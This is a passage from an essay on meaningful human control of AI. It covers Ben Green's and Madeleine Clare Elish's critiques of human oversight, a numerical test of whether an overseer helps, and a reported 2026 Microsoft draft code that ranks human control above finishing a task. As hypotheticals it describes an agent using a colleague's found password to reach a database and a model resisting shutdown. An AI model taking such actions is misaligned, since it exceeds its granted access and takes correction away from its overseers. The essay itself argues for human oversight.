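Farhadi and colleagues argue that the human should lead the team by setting its objectives, making the strategic decisions and overriding the machine when necessary. One of their main reasons is that AI often lacks common sense and a subtle grasp of human values, but this reason weakens as AI improves. Their other main reason is that human leadership preserves accountability and people's sense of agency. This reason is more durable because someone has to answer for the decision to use a machine, however capable it becomes.

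A person can lead without making the last decision. In the debate over weapons, Peter Asaro and others want a person to decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Mark Roorda replies that commanders can keep control by following proper targeting procedures before they launch the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control doesn't require closeness in time, but they doubt that present procedures are enough. A commander would have to judge the weapon's accuracy, whether it can comply with the laws of war in that place, how easily an enemy could hack it, and whether staff could deactivate it at once. Commanders who are ordered to consider all this may still lack the knowledge to do it.

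In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people can't perform the oversight expected of them, so the policies legitimise faulty algorithms. For example, an agency could buy risk-scoring software with known errors, require an official to sign each result, and treat the problem as solved. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes a similar warning that people treat human oversight as a panacea.

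In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish examines what happens to the official after something goes wrong. She compares people in automated systems to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation by putting the blame on the nearest operator. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where an indicator light led operators to believe that a valve had closed when it was stuck open. The driver approaching the cones is in the same position. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also warn against treating people as legal or ethical scapegoats.

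Defenders of meaningful human control can reply that Green and Elish describe oversight without control. Tracing is meant to ensure that someone can and will act before harm occurs, and to identify who should answer for it afterwards. The AI Act also places its oversight duties on providers and deployers, not on the employee who watches the screen. These are good replies to the claim that human control is a mistaken goal, but organisations may still fail to achieve it. The logs that deployers must keep could be used to show that an overseer had only four seconds per case, but an employer could also use them to show that the overseer clicked "approve".

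### Testing the overseer

Green proposes shifting the burden to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case and reject it. Green would keep human overseers where there is evidence that they help.

The permission-prompt study of coding agents suggests collecting some of that evidence by planting known errors among ordinary cases. But a test must also count the correct decisions that overseers reverse. Suppose software makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong. An overseer who reverses 40 per cent of the wrong decisions corrects 20 errors. If the overseer also reverses 4 per cent of the 950 correct decisions, that adds 38 errors, raising the total from 50 to 68.

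If all errors are equally bad, oversight helps only when:

share of wrong decisions reversed × 50 > share of correct decisions reversed × 950

The overseer must therefore be more than 19 times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a correct one. If the software improves until only 1 per cent of its decisions are wrong, the required ratio rises to 99, so better software can make a useful overseer harder to find. The ratio is lower when a missed error does more harm than a needless reversal. If it does ten times as much harm, the overseer in the example is worth having.

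Such a test would have to reproduce the real workload, including the end of a long shift, and people who know about planted errors may be more alert than usual. It would still give a regulator better evidence that oversight is effective than a training certificate or a stop button would.

### Microsoft's unequal bargain

In September 2026, Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct for AI models. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that the company intends it to guide model development from 2027. The code covers Microsoft's in-house AI, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, from THE Journal, reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under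 the draft, a model must accept shutdown and fail a task rather than work around the rules.

Suppose a user asks an agent for a sales report by noon, but the agent's account has no access to the database. The agent finds a colleague's password in an old file. Under Microsoft's rule, it should leave the password alone and report that it couldn't finish. The user goes without the report, at least until someone grants access, and the agent gives up a method that would have worked. The two sides' concessions differ by design, since the user can stop the agent for any reason and the agent may not resist.

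The main argument for this inequality is that an unnecessary shutdown usually wastes some work, whereas a model that wrongly resists shutdown may do harm that nobody can stop. A model that decides for itself when a rule doesn't apply also relies on its own judgement, which may be faulty.

The bargain has drawbacks, since some rules are foolish and some people will stop an agent that is doing useful work. Stopping can also be dangerous. An agent stopped halfway through moving a hospital's records might leave them unusable, so the "safe state" in Article 14 is an important addition to a stop button. Human control also does not settle which human prevails if the user, the employer and Microsoft disagree. The code is still a draft, which Microsoft had not yet used to train its models, so there is no evidence of whether they will follow it.

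### Can constraint be mutual but unequal?

Mutual constraint doesn't require equal concessions. Alice gave up more than Bob did when she led him home from the party, and Schilling and colleagues allow designers to add a hierarchy to their basic picture. If humans have priority, a model must stop when a person decides to shut it down, but it can still constrain its user by refusing to do certain things. The agent that won't use a colleague's password prevents the user from getting the report that way, just as a car that keeps to the speed limit prevents its driver from speeding.

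Meaningful human control rules out the equal authority that the Karlsruhe researchers gave their simulated partners, at least over whether to continue. The person would keep the right to end the task, but the person and the robot could still make other decisions as equals, such as negotiating a path.

People with the right to stop a machine also have to stay informed, keep up their skills and watch it closely enough to know when to stop it, and their employer has to give them time for this. If the employer doesn't, they take on the blame without gaining any control. This is worse than openly giving the machine the decision, because it hides that the machine is making it.

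The ordering of ability, authority and responsibility helps to decide whose decision should prevail at a given moment, a question that Schilling and colleagues left open. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues hold that only humans can be responsible, but the responsible human need not be the one nearest the machine. Like Abbink and colleagues, they favour shared control in fast-changing conditions, which would give the driver a better chance of seeing the cones in time. If the car has been driving itself and only 1.5 seconds are left, it should brake by itself, and the manufacturer should be responsible for how it brakes.
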